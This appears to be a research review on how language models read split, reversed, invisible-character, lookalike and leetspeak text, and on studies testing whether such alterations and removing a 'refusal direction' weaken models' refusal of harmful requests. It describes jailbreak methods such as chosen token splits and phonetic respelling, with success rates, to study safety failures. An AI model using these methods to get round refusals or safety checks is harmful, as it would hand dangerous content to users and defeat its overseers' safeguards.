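|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The larger models lost only a few points. The models' written reasoning contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to reassemble them.

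The researchers then placed one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. They chose the invisible characters at random from the 256 variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. The word *the* becomes six tokens when one selector follows each letter, three of which are noise. DeepSeek-Reasoner and the two Qwen models in the next table wrote out their reasoning before answering.

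| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Added noise hurt performance far more than fragmentation did. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 93.6% to 88.3% when its input was split into characters, and to 10.0% when an invisible character was also added after each one. For Qwen3-30B without written reasoning, splitting lowered the score by 2.7 points and the noise lowered it by another 48. A result for one kind of alteration is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both reduce a word to single letters.

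Regular noise was easier to ignore than random noise. In one setting, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% with the same variation selector throughout and 2.2% with random selectors.

Adding visible characters lowered scores more than adding invisible ones. Qwen3-30B's score fell to 3.2% with one A after each character, which was lower than with two. The tokeniser had joined many of the added letters to their neighbours, so the model received familiar tokens unrelated to the original words. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, one A no longer did more damage than two. This suggests that familiar but wrong tokens can mislead a model more than a series of single letters does.

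### How models put the words back together

A person given such a text might spot the pattern, cross out every second character and copy the rest. Zhuo and colleagues expected models to do something similar, and they found that Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With one invisible character per letter, 67.3% of its replies contained a clean version. Only a third of these versions were accurate, but when they were, the model's final answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 33% when it wrote no clean version.

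The model did not seem to produce the clean text by copying letter by letter. It wrote *the* as one ordinary token, not as t, h and e, even after the researchers had shown it a worked example in single-character tokens.

Zhuo and colleagues found further evidence by putting irrelevant background sentences before each problem. Without written reasoning, the longest background barely changed Qwen3-30B's accuracy on clean text, from 94.1% to 93.2%. When the text had one invisible character per letter, the same background lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. A rule such as "skip every second character" should work as well on the tenth sentence as on the first. The researchers therefore think that the model recovers the meaning gradually and imperfectly as it processes the input, then writes the clean text from that meaning. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not trace the process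 in full.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the rebuilt words inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a vector for every token position, and these intermediate vectors are its hidden states. The researchers gave three models text in single-character tokens and compared each hidden state with the model's own table of token vectors. If the token for *water* was among the five best matches at any position, they counted *water* as recovered at that layer. The recovery score of a layer is

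R = (number of distinct standard tokens recovered) / (number of distinct standard tokens in the text).

At their best layers, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% depending on the benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55%. The input contained none of these tokens, so the models had assembled them from letters.

The rebuilt words might still have been a by-product that the model never used. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed them. If h is the hidden state at one of the word's letters and w is the vector for the word, they replaced h with

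h − ⟨h, w⟩w,

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points in the direction of w. The subtraction is meant to take out the part of the hidden state that represents the word and leave the rest. When they did this from the early layers onwards, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. When they started in the later layers, accuracy hardly changed. The models seem to need the whole word early on, to work out what the sentence means, and can do without it afterwards.

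The researchers also blocked attention between letters of the same word in the early layers. Attention moves information from one position to another, and blocking it lowered both the recovery scores and the accuracy. This fits the idea that the model gathers the letters of a word together before it interprets the word.

Recovery scores do not explain why some models handle unusual tokens better than others. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% of the tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Timing accounts for some of this difference, because Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others too late to affect its answer. Yang and colleagues found that models with earlier recovery were more robust than others in the same family, but could not explain the differences between families.

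These experiments kept every letter of the original, whereas *w4t3r* lacks two, which a model would have to infer.

### Reversed text

Some familiar pieces in a reversed word may mislead the model, as the added letter A did. For example, *net* now stands for *ten*.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, reported that publicly available pre-trained models could not understand reversed text. They reversed the order of the tokens, not the letters, so *the water is cold* would become *cold is water the*. They measured the loss, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. When they trained Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, further on reversed text, the loss started high and fell quickly, but it stayed above the loss for normal text. A high loss is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, because a model can fail to predict a sentence and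 still answer a question about it.

Models trained from scratch on reversed text had no such difficulty. When Yu and colleagues trained models on normal and reversed text, the two losses fell along almost identical curves, in English and in other languages. More than half of the texts they examined were slightly easier to predict backwards.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, reversed the letters. They trained models of three sizes, all with the design of GPT-2, on twenty years of neuroscience publications. One set of models read the text normally. The other read it with all the characters in reverse order and had its own tokeniser, which had learned its merges from reversed text. The test consisted of 200 pairs of research abstracts, in which one of each pair had an altered result. The model's choice was the abstract with the lower perplexity, which is

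exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where t is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens.

The backward models were slightly better at picking the real abstract, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238). With only three models in each direction, the test could have missed a modest difference either way. The largest models in both directions outperformed human neuroscientists. The backward models had higher perplexity throughout, but the comparison is not exact because perplexity is averaged per token and the two sets of models used different tokenisers.

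*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* offers a theoretical reason for the similar results. Predicting a text one token at a time is, in principle, equally hard forwards and backwards, because the probability of the whole text is the same whether one calculates it token by token from the front or from the back. The argument concerns the best score any model could reach, and the paper includes no experiments. One direction may still be harder for a real model to learn from limited data.

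A language model can therefore learn to read backwards, but an ordinary one is trained almost entirely on text that runs forwards. There appear to be no comparable tests of how well the models of 2026 read letter-reversed text, and the results for Llama 2 are a poor guide to how they would perform. A model that writes out its reasoning could also reverse the letters one step at a time, which Yu and colleagues' measure would not capture.

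### Upside-down text and other unusual letters

Daniel and Pal gave fifteen models short prompts, mainly the question "Can you understand me?", written in 38 sets of unusual characters. The sets included upside-down and mirrored text, mathematical and full-width letters, Braille, and variants of Greek and Japanese characters. The researchers recorded a comprehension error when a model failed to understand the prompt, and a hallucination when it produced incorrect or misleading information, such as an answer to a question nobody had asked.

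| Model | Comprehension errors (of 38) | Hallucinations (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 31 | 6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 21 | 16 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 17 |
| Command R+ | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 35 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 |
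| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 |

The first column is misleading by itself. Mixtral made only two comprehension errors, but it hallucinated on 35 of the other 36 character sets, so it understood almost nothing. GPT-3.5 tended to treat prompts in unusual letters as requests for a Python program. Llama 2 mistook a prompt in one style of mathematical letters for a question about linear algebra, where such letters usually occur.

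For upside-down text, two of the fifteen models made comprehension errors and seven hallucinated, so at most six read it correctly. Daniel and Pal left phonetic notation out of the main test because it is common on the internet, and their first trials suggested most models could already read it. Upside-down text uses many of the same letters as phonetic notation, but in unfamiliar sequences.

A model can also recognise a letter without being able to read words written with it. GPT-4 identified a single letter from a bold Greek alphabet meant for mathematics but could not interpret a simple Greek greeting in the same alphabet.

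These results are now out of date, and newer tests suggest that models can easily read rotated text. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) examines models that accept both images and text. In a part of the experiment without images, it reports that the models had little trouble reading a string rotated by 180 degrees. They did much worse when they had to predict what a normal string would look like after the rotation, especially if it had several characters.

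Lookalike characters still cause occasional failures. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), another paper on discouraging cheating, found that popular models recognise many lookalikes but not all. Google's Gemini, for example, did not recognise one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

Sans AI, a tool from RMIT University in Melbourne, uses several of these alterations to keep AI systems from reading people's posts. In *Sans AI*, MacWright (2026) examined the tool's output in December 2026. Its social media mode stores the letters of each word in reverse order and adds control characters that make a browser display them the right way round. It also replaces some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. A reader sees *Okay*, but a program that collects the text gets something like *yakO*.

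Another mode, for websites, replaces each letter with a character from a range to which Unicode assigns no meaning, and supplies a font that displays these characters as normal letters. Text altered by the social-media mode still contains plenty of clues for a model, because reversed words and lookalikes indicate the original letters. The website mode leaves far fewer clues, because nothing in a model's training links these characters to particular letters. The model would have to solve the text like a cipher or read an image of the page.

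MacWright expects the social-media mode to disrupt automated collection only mildly. It is more certain to cause problems for blind people and others who use screen readers, because that software also reads the stored characters rather than what appears on the screen.

### Do stronger models understand more?

In most of these tests, more capable models were better at understanding the altered text. The three models that Zheng and colleagues compared ranked in the same order for robustness as for normal accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues found that, within each model family, larger models handled single-character tokens and invisible characters better. Of the fifteen models Daniel and Pal tested, the most capable at the time generally misread the fewest prompts.

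However, general ability does not explain everything. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it lost twice as many points when Zhuo and colleagues split the text into characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar exceptions in 27 languages. Ghosh and Jyothi moved the token boundaries in six sets of questions and measured how much of its accuracy each model lost.

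| Model | Average accuracy, standard tokens | Share lost, random splits | Share lost, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama and Qwen were almost equally accurate with standard tokens, but Llama lost more than twice as much accuracy as Qwen with either kind of split. Gemma was the most accurate of the three, but Qwen handled text split into single characters better. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness to unusual splits is a separate property that depends partly on the language and on how the tokeniser treats it.

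English was among the languages most robust to unusual splitting. Models have seen a great deal of English, and their tokenisers keep most English words whole or nearly so. Further splitting did more harm in languages whose words normally break into many tokens. Similarly, models were more likely to get an English question wrong after its token boundaries moved if it had more tokens per word to begin with. High scores on English benchmarks may therefore overstate how well a model reads fragmented text in other languages.

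Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and six other languages out of their main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, leaving little to break up further.

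## Does splitting a word differently weaken refusal?

Models can often read fragmented words. To test how fragmentation affects refusal, researchers send models harmful requests in plain and altered form and compare the replies. If only the altered version gets a harmful answer, the new tokens may have weakened the refusal, or the alteration may have removed a word that normally leads to one. If the altered version gets a harmless answer, the model may have misread the request. The available experiments differ mainly in how well they separate these explanations.

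### The refusal gap

The opening of a reply largely determines the rest, so Li and colleagues measured refusal at the first token of the reply. The refusal gap is

gap = (highest score among refusing first words) − (highest score among complying first words).

The refusing words include *I* (as in "I cannot") and *Sorry*, and the complying words include *Sure* and *Here*. Suppose the most likely refusing word scores 14 for an unaltered request and the most likely complying word scores 5. The gap is +9, which predicts a refusal. If the scores for an altered version are 8 and 10, the gap is −2, which predicts an answer.

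The scores are logarithmic, so the refusing word is e^gap times as likely as the complying one, and each point of the gap changes that ratio by a factor of about 2.7. At a gap of +9, the refusing word is about 8,100 times as likely, while at −2 the complying word is about 7.4 times as likely.

The gap shows changes too small to alter the reply, and it avoids the need to decide whether a nonsensical reply is a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and used a safety classifier as a second check. Under the phrase rule alone, a nonsensical reply to a request the model could not read counts as compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a standard test of refusal, counted nonsensical replies as refusals. When it encoded or encrypted harmful requests, the compliance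 rate fell by 15 to 68 percentage points, mostly because the models could not understand the requests.

The first word does carry a good deal of information about whether a model is refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined how two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, answered questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama began most of its refusals with *I*, and Qwen began most of its refusals with *I* or *As*. Almost none of their non-refusals began that way. But 31.2% of Llama's non-refusals began with *The* and 28.2% with *To*, and neither word is on Li and colleagues' list of complying words. A model can therefore have a positive gap when it is about to answer.

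Li and colleagues compared the gap with each of four models' replies to 100 harmful requests. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the larger gap 84% of the time (chance would be 50%). This was 98% for Llama-3.1-8B, 91% for Qwen-3-4B, 80% for Mistral-7B and only 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The refusal rate rose from 0% for negative gaps to 94% for gaps above 20, so a gap of +9 is far from guaranteeing refusal. Mistral's average gap on plain harmful requests was +9.0, yet it refused only 104 of 200.

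### Splits chosen to lower the gap

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for safety testing, and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They added spaces inside words, which splits the tokens but keeps every letter, and chose the splits that lowered the gap. An AI judge then assessed the replies from four of the models.

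| Model | Positive gap, plain text (of 50) | Gap turned negative | Fully harmful reply | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not judged | not judged | not judged |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 | 11 | 25 |

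The gap turned negative on 80% to 100% of the requests that the models were initially predicted to refuse. These rates are partly due to the researchers choosing splits that would make the gap negative. When they put spaces in random places instead, the gap of Qwen-3-4B turned negative on 29% of requests, compared with 86% for the chosen splits. The 86% indicates how often someone who can read the model's scores could turn the gap negative, while the 29% is closer to the effect of stray spaces.

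A negative gap is also only a prediction about the first word of the reply. Of the 167 replies that the judge assessed, 18% were fully harmful, 30% were partly harmful and 52% were not harmful. The last group includes replies that began by complying and then refused, replies that gave only general information, and replies that answered a different question. Across the four models, 80 of the 189 requests that had a positive gap in plain text (42%) led to replies that were at least partly harmful.

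Some of those 80 might have occurred without any splitting, because the experiment selected requests by their gap and not by whether the model had refused them. This matters most for Mistral, which had a positive gap on all 50 requests but did not refuse almost half of the 200 plain requests in the larger set. Its 30 harmful or partly harmful replies out of 46 are therefore hard to interpret. Llama refused 180 of those 200 plain requests, so its 22 harmful or partly harmful replies out of 39 are better evidence that splitting weakened refusal.

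The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the first 300 characters of each reply. It would have missed harmful details that came later, and it may have classed some replies as harmful because their openings seemed compliant. In another part of the study, a second AI judge agreed with it on 79.4% of replies. No person checked the labels. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, for which there is no comparable measurement.

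### Is the splitting responsible?

An alteration could lower the gap for reasons other than fragmentation, so Li and colleagues ran several further tests. Other studies help to interpret the results.

One test shows that changing a request's tokens is not enough by itself to weaken refusal. The researchers replaced single letters in the requests with each of the remaining letters of the alphabet, making about 520,000 replacements across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% moved the gap by more than one point in Llama, 15% in Mistral, 19% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 25% in Qwen-3-4B. These shares include changes in either direction, so some replacements made refusal more likely.

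The replacements that affected the gap tended to fall in words connected with the harm. An AI model had labelled these words without access to the gap measurements. In neutral words, replacing a letter barely changed the gap at three quarters or more of the positions. Li and colleagues describe the sensitive positions as a small fraction of the text, but in their own count, between 35% and 63% of positions, depending on the model, had at least one replacement that moved the gap by more than a point.

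Replacing a letter can also change a word's meaning, as when *water* becomes *later*. The model's input then contains no sign that the writer meant *water*. A similar change in a harmful request could lower the gap because the request now appears to mean something different, rather than because its tokens are shorter.

In a second test, the researchers added a sixth model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and altered one word at a time in 200 harmful requests. The word was either relevant to safety or neutral. They first measured how often replies contained no refusal phrase. With one altered version of each request, the rate was 5% to 18% for safety-relevant words and 1% to 11% for neutral ones, and it was higher for safety-relevant words in all six models. When the researchers tried up to 200 versions of each request and counted a success if any version got a reply without a refusal phrase, the gap between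 the two kinds of word grew to between 16 and 28 percentage points.

The difference was less consistent when an AI judge assessed whether the replies were harmful. Altering safety-relevant words led to more harmful replies than altering neutral words in four of the six models. The two kinds of word had about the same effect in Mistral, and neutral words had slightly more effect in Qwen-2.5-72B, by far the largest model tested. The two measures probably differ because a model sometimes fails to recognise an altered word and gives a harmless answer to some other question. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a successful attack under the first measure but not the second.

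Even if altering safety-relevant words weakened refusal more than altering other words, this would not show that the different split was the cause, because refusal can also depend on single words in ordinary spelling. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) is mainly about how a single alarming word can cause over-refusal, but it also reports that models refused harmful requests less often when the word most strongly linked to refusal was replaced. The replies became only slightly more harmful, by at most 0.04 on one safety classifier's score. Misspelling an alarming word may therefore weaken refusal partly because the original word is gone, whatever tokens replace it.

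The most direct test of splitting compares changes that break up a word's tokens with changes that leave them whole. Li and colleagues tried eight kinds of Unicode change on Qwen-3-4B that add tokens beside a word without splitting it. On average these moved the gap by 0.48 points, while ordinary spaces inside words moved it by 1.07. Splitting had a little over twice the effect, which supports the idea that it matters. But the result comes from one model, and the added tokens had some effect even though they left the words intact.

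Both averages are small compared with the gaps on plain requests, which averaged +9.0 in Mistral, +13.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B and +15.7 in Llama. A single, more or less random split will rarely bring a gap of that size below zero. This helps explain why random spaces succeeded so much less often than chosen ones.

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues split harmful requests into different tokens without changing the text, and three small models became more likely to comply. Since the text was the same, the change in tokens must have made the difference. This is the best evidence that a different split can weaken refusal. It does not show how much of the effect of leetspeak or other altered text has the same cause, because altering the text also makes the request harder to read.

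### Typing errors

Most people who misspell a word are not trying to influence the model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cite an estimate that over 40% of messages to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. They tested how such errors affect Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

The lighter errors changed about three characters near the end of a message, as a hurried typist might, and the heavier ones put a wrong letter from a neighbouring key into every second word. For 50 harmful requests, an AI judge compared each model's reply to the clean version with its reply to a misspelled version, assessing 294 pairs in all.

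The model made the same choice both times in 267 pairs. It switched from answering to refusing in 12 pairs and from refusing to answering in 15. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that typing errors in general make these models more compliant. But most of the switches to answering occurred with the heavier errors, where a model that had refused a request in clean text occasionally gave general information about the subject instead.

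The errors also changed how much information the models gave. Replies to harmful requests were equivalent in 82% to 88% of pairs with the lighter errors, depending on the model, and in 63% to 76% with the heavier ones. The judge found that the models had nearly always interpreted the request the same way, so most of the other differences must have been in the content or detail of the reply rather than in whether the model refused.

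### Leetspeak, lookalikes and invisible characters

Li and colleagues also tried seven kinds of random alteration on Qwen-3-4B, including leetspeak, scrambled letters and added spaces. With each kind, the model gave fully harmful answers to between one and six of 200 requests. These numbers are too small to rank the alterations, and they are far below the 86% of requests on which chosen splits turned the same model's gap negative. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often this model gives fully harmful answers to altered text.

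In the largest comparison of these forms, most of them lowered the rate of harmful answers. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, rewrote each of 300 harmful requests in six forms and sent the originals and the rewrites to five open models. Maddula classified each reply as a harmful answer, a safe reply, a misunderstanding or too unclear to classify. The table gives the results for four of the forms. The last column leaves out Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful answers in the study.

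| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Safe reply | Misunderstood | Harmful answer, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Lookalike characters, with emoji | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Invisible characters beside the words | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Leetspeak, with emoji | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 0.9% |

Harmful answers fell with leetspeak mostly because the models misunderstood the requests. The models had given harmful answers to 343 of the plain requests. Given the same requests in leetspeak, they misunderstood 242, replied safely to 67, gave harmful answers to 26 and gave unclear replies to the other eight. Mistral once read the leetspeak for *step-by-step*, which contained the number 573 twice, as a request to download an image of 573 by 573 pixels.

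Another measure is how many requests received a harmful answer only after the alteration. Leetspeak produced 36 harmful answers, but 26 were to requests that the same model had already answered harmfully in plain text. The other ten were new, out of 1,157 cases in which the plain request had not received a harmful answer. Lookalike characters produced 46 new ones, or about 4%. Some of these new harmful answers are probably due to chance, because Maddula sent each version once, with settings that make replies vary between attempts.

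In four of the five models, lookalike characters left the rate of harmful answers nearly unchanged, at 5.8% for plain text and 6.4% with lookalikes. These models usually understood the altered words and were about as likely to refuse as with plain text. The pooled rate is lower with lookalikes, but the whole decrease comes from the fifth model, Mistral, which misunderstood more of the altered requests.

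Misunderstanding does not fully explain the leetspeak result either. Excluding Mistral, about 1% of answers to the leetspeak requests that the models understood were harmful, compared with about 6% for plain text. The models may have treated the odd spelling as suspicious, or they may have been able to read the simpler requests but not the ones they would otherwise have answered. The study counts a short refusal as safe even if the model understood only part of the request, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

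The study has other limits. Its leetspeak replaced several common letters wherever they occurred, which is much harder to read than a word with one digit in it. The lookalike and leetspeak versions also added emoji, and the versions with invisible characters changed the wording. The models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse at reading. The study included no harmless requests for comparison. On a sample of 25 difficult cases, a human checker agreed with the AI judge only 60% of the time. The checker reviewed 150 replies in all and disagreed with the judge on 17. In the most common type of disagreement (7 of the 17), the judge recorded the reply as a misunderstanding and the checker recorded it as safe.

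Maddula also tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, under partly different settings and reported the results separately. The model misunderstood only 12 of the 300 leetspeak requests and gave harmful answers to five, compared with three in plain text. It could read leetspeak and still refused nearly all of the requests, so a model that reads leetspeak better is not necessarily easier to mislead.

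Removing letters had a modest effect in another set of models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of a defence, removed all the vowels from harmful requests, so *water* would become *wtr*. Without the defence, five models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 9% of these requests, averaging 3.5%. Llama 3 8B had the highest rate. For two standard encodings, which leave nothing resembling the original word, the average was below 0.5%.

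### Respelling by sound

People writing informally often spell words as they sound, such as *dezain* for *design*. In India they may also mix Hindi and English in one sentence and write both in Latin letters. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) compared 460 harmful requests in English, in mixed Hindi and English, and in mixed text with key words respelled. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over six settings for the randomness of the replies.

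| Model | English | Mixed languages | Mixed and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

The large difference between the first and last columns for GPT-4o-mini and Llama combines the effects of mixing languages and respelling. Mixing the languages raised Llama's rate by 28 percentage points, and respelling then added 29. For GPT-4o-mini, the increases were 14 and 26 points. Respelling lowered the rate in the other two models, by 10 points in Gemma and 6 in Mistral.

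The models' ability to read the text probably explains some of this contrast. Aswal and Jaiswal measured the share of non-refusal replies that were relevant to the original request. After the respelling, this share was still 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 95% for Llama, but it fell from 89% to 65% for Gemma and from 94% to 74% for Mistral.

The study has no English version with respelled words, so it does not show the effect of respelling without the mixture of languages. The last step also changes more than the spelling. In one published example, the researchers also replaced an English word with its Hindi equivalent. The increases for GPT-4o-mini and Llama suggest that words that sound familiar but are spelled oddly can weaken refusal in mixed text, but they do not isolate the effect of the tokens.

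### Reversed and upside-down text

No controlled study appears to have measured refusal when a request's words are reversed or its letters are turned upside down and nothing else is changed. *FlipAttack* (2024) tested reversed requests together with added instructions, which could themselves have affected refusal. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reverses the letters of each word, but it measures how well models reason, not whether they refuse. Daniel and Pal included upside-down letters in their tests and reported that unusual characters weakened the safeguards of several models, but they also put other pressure on the models and did not compare different ways of splitting the same words.

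Results for other alterations are a poor substitute. Reversed and upside-down words have few characters per token, but so does leetspeak. Some of the models Maddula tested usually misunderstood requests in leetspeak, and others usually refused them. Having few characters per token therefore does not predict whether a model will answer a harmful request, refuse it or fail to understand it.

To test this directly, researchers would need to send a model the same harmful requests in plain, reversed and upside-down text, without extra instructions. They would also need to ask harmless questions in each form to measure how well the model can read it, and have judges distinguish refusals from misunderstandings. To separate the effect of the tokens from that of the unfamiliar spelling, they would also have to test the plain text split into equally short tokens.

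## What changes inside the model when refusal fails?

The experiments so far compared what goes into a model with what comes out. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also examine the calculations in between. They can look for where the calculations for a plain request and an altered one begin to differ, and test which differences affect the reply.

Each layer adds an update to the model's hidden states through attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to score every possible next token. In a chat model, that position holds a marker token, because the software follows the user's message with a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. These markers are the same for plain and altered requests, so any difference in the final hidden state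 must come from the request through attention.

### The refusal direction

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* applied this idea to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers recorded hidden states at the marker tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

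r = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests).

They calculated this vector for every layer and marker position, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. When they added r to the hidden states, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the part of each hidden state that lay along r, the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

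Later work has complicated this result. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. According to *Minionese* (2026), it found that whole families of directions can each control refusal. In at least one newer model, however, no single direction seems to do so. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three candidate directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Removing one turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing another changed none. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

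The original method also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because harmful requests are usually the ones a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied exceptions, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. Hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and mainly by whether the model refused at the last marker token. The researchers calculated a separate direction from each position.

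To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ in effect, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same change would have made the model refuse to carry out the request. When they left out the markers that follow the request, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B.

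A model can therefore give a harmful answer while its hidden states still mark the request as harmful. *SafeDepth* (2026) counted 62 such cases among 200 harmful requests, measured at layer 20 of the model it studied. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of getting past refusal, but not respelled or respaced words. Separate evidence is needed to show whether altered text leaves the harm signal in place.

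### Which tokens contribute to a refusal

Token attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to an output score. A common version, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token along the way. For a token with vector x and neutral vector b, the attribution is

A = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ g(t) dt,

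where g(t) is the gradient of the score with respect to that token's vector when the input is a fraction t of the way from neutral to real. The attributions of all the tokens add up to the total change in the score. They describe how one score divides among the tokens of one input. They do not show what the model would do if a token changed, and they depend on the choice of neutral input.

Aswal and Jaiswal applied this method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the score for a refusal that begins "I cannot provide". In the plain English version of their main example, the words *hate*, *speech* and *discrimination* contributed strongly to this score up to layer 8, and *hate* and *speech* did so up to layer 16. A version that mixed Hindi and English gave a similar pattern. In the respelled version, the tokeniser split a misspelling of *hate* into two short pieces, and the sensitive words contributed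 much less. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that splitting the words suppressed the signal that normally leads to refusal.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The study chose its examples by outcome, taking requests that seldom led to harmful answers in mixed text but did so at least half the time after respelling. It did not examine respelled requests that the model still refused. If attribution also falls in those requests, the drop does not explain why refusal fails.

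The plots also leave out every token with an attribution score between −0.20 and 0.20. If a whole word has an attribution score of 0.30 and its two pieces have 0.15 each after splitting, the total is unchanged but the word disappears from the plot.

The respelled version of this example also replaces several ordinary English words with Hindi ones, and *discrimination* with the Hindi word *bhedbhaav*, which the tokeniser splits into five pieces. Aswal and Jaiswal say in their summary that *speech* lost attribution along with *hate*, although *speech* kept its usual spelling.

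Other work confirms that a word can lose attribution without being split. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, compared English questions with versions that mixed in another language but used normal spelling. In one example, the attribution of the English word *immigrants* fell from 0.87 to 0.41 in the mixed version, and that of *deface* fell from 0.79 to 0.28. Both words appeared unchanged in the two versions, so the surrounding text must have caused the drops.

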